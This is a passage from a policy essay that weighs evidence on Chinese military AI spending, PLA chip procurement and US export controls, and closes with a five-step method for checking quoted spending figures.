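McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA asks for AI systems built on models that Chinese companies trained on American-designed chips, and also tries to get the chips itself. One unit, for example, wanted a DeepSeek-based system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack" functions. McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

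Procurement documents support this argument better than spending estimates do, because a few credible requests are enough to show that the PLA wants the chips, whatever it spends on AI in total. The requests don't show how much the chips help the PLA, and McFaul and Bresnick say their evidence can't establish how widely it uses them. Many of the requests also require Chinese technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, though he acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers had got some computers containing Nvidia's AI chips into China.

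The argument about models is harder for Nvidia to answer, because it applies even if the PLA owns no chips. Billman, in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, cites a finding that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. She also cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024, and that these chips supplied up to 40% of the computing power for training AI models there. If Chinese companies had fewer chips, the PLA would probably have weaker models to choose from.

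American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) extends this reasoning by treating any export of advanced AI chips to China as support for the Chinese military. This is like counting all Chinese AI spending as military. The approach avoids a difficult measurement, but it can't distinguish a chip that improves a shopping site from one that improves a targeting system.

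CSET drew a different conclusion from similar evidence in 2022. Its report *Silicon Twist* found the PLA ordering American-designed AI chips, but warned that an embargo on exports to China could be counterproductive for American security and economic interests. It recommended that the government collect more open-source intelligence and adopt new controls on high-end chips. Language models have since made chips more valuable to the PLA, which is a reason to reconsider that warning. But the decision also depends on the cost to American companies and on how quickly China develops substitutes, two questions that McFaul and Bresnick explicitly left aside.

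Two months later, Bresnick (2026) makes a more limited case for controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calling them a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which amounts to less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce, so China can't yet replace foreign chips. But some military uses, particularly image recognition, don't need advanced chips, and smugglers get around the rules. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) also finds that controls impose measurable costs, but that tightening them brings less benefit as Chinese firms adapt.

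The Trump administration's choices show that the evidence settled little. In December 2025 it began to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bresnick says China's own controls on rare earth materials had alarmed Washington into seeking a truce. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Senator Elissa Slotkin as telling a 2026 hearing that, given the importance of winning, "I cannot for the life of me understand" the decision to sell the chips. A better estimate of the PLA's spending probably would not have changed either side's view.

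### The arms-race argument

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Donald Trump and Joe Biden both believe that America must keep its lead in AI or face a world dominated by communist China. Applied to military budgets, the argument has four premises, each of which could be true without the next: China spends heavily on military AI, the spending produces capability, the capability threatens the United States, and American spending is the remedy.

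The argument that China spends heavily on military AI is that its leaders have made intelligentization a priority, its announced defence budget is growing by 7% a year, and the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But every figure based on actual contracts is small, and ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* put the capital spending of China's technology companies at about a tenth of what their American competitors spent.

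Those who stress the threat can reply that secrecy justifies caution, because a government that underestimates a rival may lose a war, while one that overestimates it may only waste money. This is a good reason to plan for more than the visible contracts show. But secrecy would justify assuming $3 billion or $30 billion equally well, so anyone who relies on this argument should say what evidence would lower the estimate. Secrecy is also a reason to spend more on finding out what rivals invest.

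China has built so many ships that it is easy to believe its spending on military AI will become capability too. Military AI can also be cheap when companies release good models openly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2025 that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter. His research on China's "diffusion deficit" suggests that the country is worse at spreading new technology into wide use than at inventing it. An article in China Leadership Monitor also criticises the debate for focusing too much on who makes the next breakthrough. The objection may be weaker for the PLA, because an army can order its units to adopt a system, which a government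 can't easily do with a whole economy. But PLA authors' own complaints about scarce data and unprepared officers are consistent with Ding's research.

**The capability threatens the United States.** The PLA has asked for software to find American ships and submarines, and has bought systems to simulate Taiwan operations. The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes a "historic military buildup" that has left the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", according to McBride's *China's military buildup makes US vulnerable, says Pentagon report*. McBride's article is mostly about nuclear weapons and missiles, so it is better evidence of a Chinese threat than of an AI threat. The White House's security strategy, published shortly before the Pentagon report, emphasized the Western Hemisphere more than China.

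Michael Swaine's objection about threat inflation has a history. In 1981 the Reagan administration began publishing *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated account of Soviet weapons, and printed 36,000 copies of the first edition. The Bulwark credits it with rallying Americans behind Reagan's military build-up. Nearly a decade after the last edition, House Republicans unhappy with shrinking defence budgets copied the idea and required an annual report on China's military.

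The Bulwark's author approves of both publications, so this is good evidence of how they served budget debates, but not that their contents were wrong. Judging the claims by the motives behind them could lead a reader to wrongly accept or reject them, so the reader has to check the claims themselves.

Companies now have a stake too. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat.

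American spending is the remedy, and the best evidence for this is the recent use of military AI. Stanley said that AI-enabled systems helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, and that work which "once took days now takes seconds". If AI makes that much difference, an army without it would be at a serious disadvantage, and acquiring it requires funding.

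A larger budget is one of several possible responses. Bresnick recommends protecting American forces against Chinese AI-enabled surveillance and experimenting so that they adopt useful tools sooner. Some of this costs little. MIT Technology Review reported that experts warned too much focus on military AI could hurt fundamental research in the US. More American spending may also lead China to spend more.

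### Chinese responses

China has long treated American forces as a model as well as a danger. Yue Gang, a former PLA colonel, told the South China Morning Post in 2021 that America's quick victory in the 1991 Gulf War was "an eye-opening event for the PLA" and convinced China that it needed high-tech weapons. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for developing AI. In her speech, Jamieson also described Russia's AI plan as modelled on the Pentagon's new AI centre.

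These accounts make it plausible that American spending encourages Chinese spending, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. China also has its own reasons to buy military AI, such as distrust of its officers' decisions. If China would build the same systems anyway, the United States would gain nothing by holding back.

Chinese officials criticise American budgets without estimating how much of them goes to AI. In April 2025, after reports that the US defence budget would reach $1 trillion, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Zhang Xiaogang said this total exposed the "bellicose nature" of the United States. Xinhua's *Wanton use of force will not make America great again* (2025) reports that he also said America kept pouring money into weapons despite heavy debt.

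Published Chinese estimates of American military AI spending are much harder to find than American estimates of China's, perhaps partly because analysts in Beijing can download the Pentagon's budget. But budget documents can mislead too. Congress has not granted most of the Pentagon's 2027 request for its drone office, so a Chinese planner who responded to that request would be trying to match spending that may never happen.

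Some Chinese officials and scholars have called for restraint. CNAS reported in 2019 that Chinese officials and a PLA scholar were interested in measures similar to arms control, and that a Chinese white paper urged countries to avoid an AI arms race. Such statements are easy to make, and the PLA was pursuing intelligentization at the same time, but they give American negotiators something specific to ask about.

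### Checking a quoted figure

A reader can check most quoted figures in five steps:

1. **Origin.** Find the first publication and see who calculated the number and how. If the trail ends at a speech or a post, treat the number as unsourced, however many articles repeat it.
2. **Year.** Look for the year of the data, which may be earlier than the year of publication. A forecast should come with the date on which someone made it.
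3. **Scope.** Establish whose money it is and what it buys. Check whether it covers only the armed forces, whether it includes drones, and whether it is for research, equipment or both.
4. **Stage of money.** Find out whether the money is a target, a request, an appropriation, a contract or a payment, and how many years it covers.
5. **Currency.** Find the exchange rate and its date, or whether the analyst used purchasing power parity or American prices.

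| | $70 billion | $1.6 billion | $4 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A general's speech, possibly drawing on a world market forecast | CSET study | A social media post |
| Year | 2020, forecast by 2018 | Contracts from 2020, budget from 2021 | Presented as current |
| Scope | All AI spending in China, as stated | PLA equipment, including autonomous vehicles | The military plus unspecified subsidies |
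| Stage of money | Forecast | A share of contracts applied to an announced budget | Unknown |
| Currency | Dollars, with no conversion given | Yuan at the market rate | Unknown |

An analyst comparing two countries' spending has to hold both figures to the same criteria, whatever those are. The requirements that Colvin and colleagues set for civilian research spending don't suit purchases of military equipment.

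If a figure fails a step but is still the best one available, a writer can put the answers into the sentence. For the $1.6 billion, the sentence would read, "In 2021, CSET estimated from the previous year's public contracts that the PLA spent about $1.6 billion a year on equipment involving AI or autonomy."
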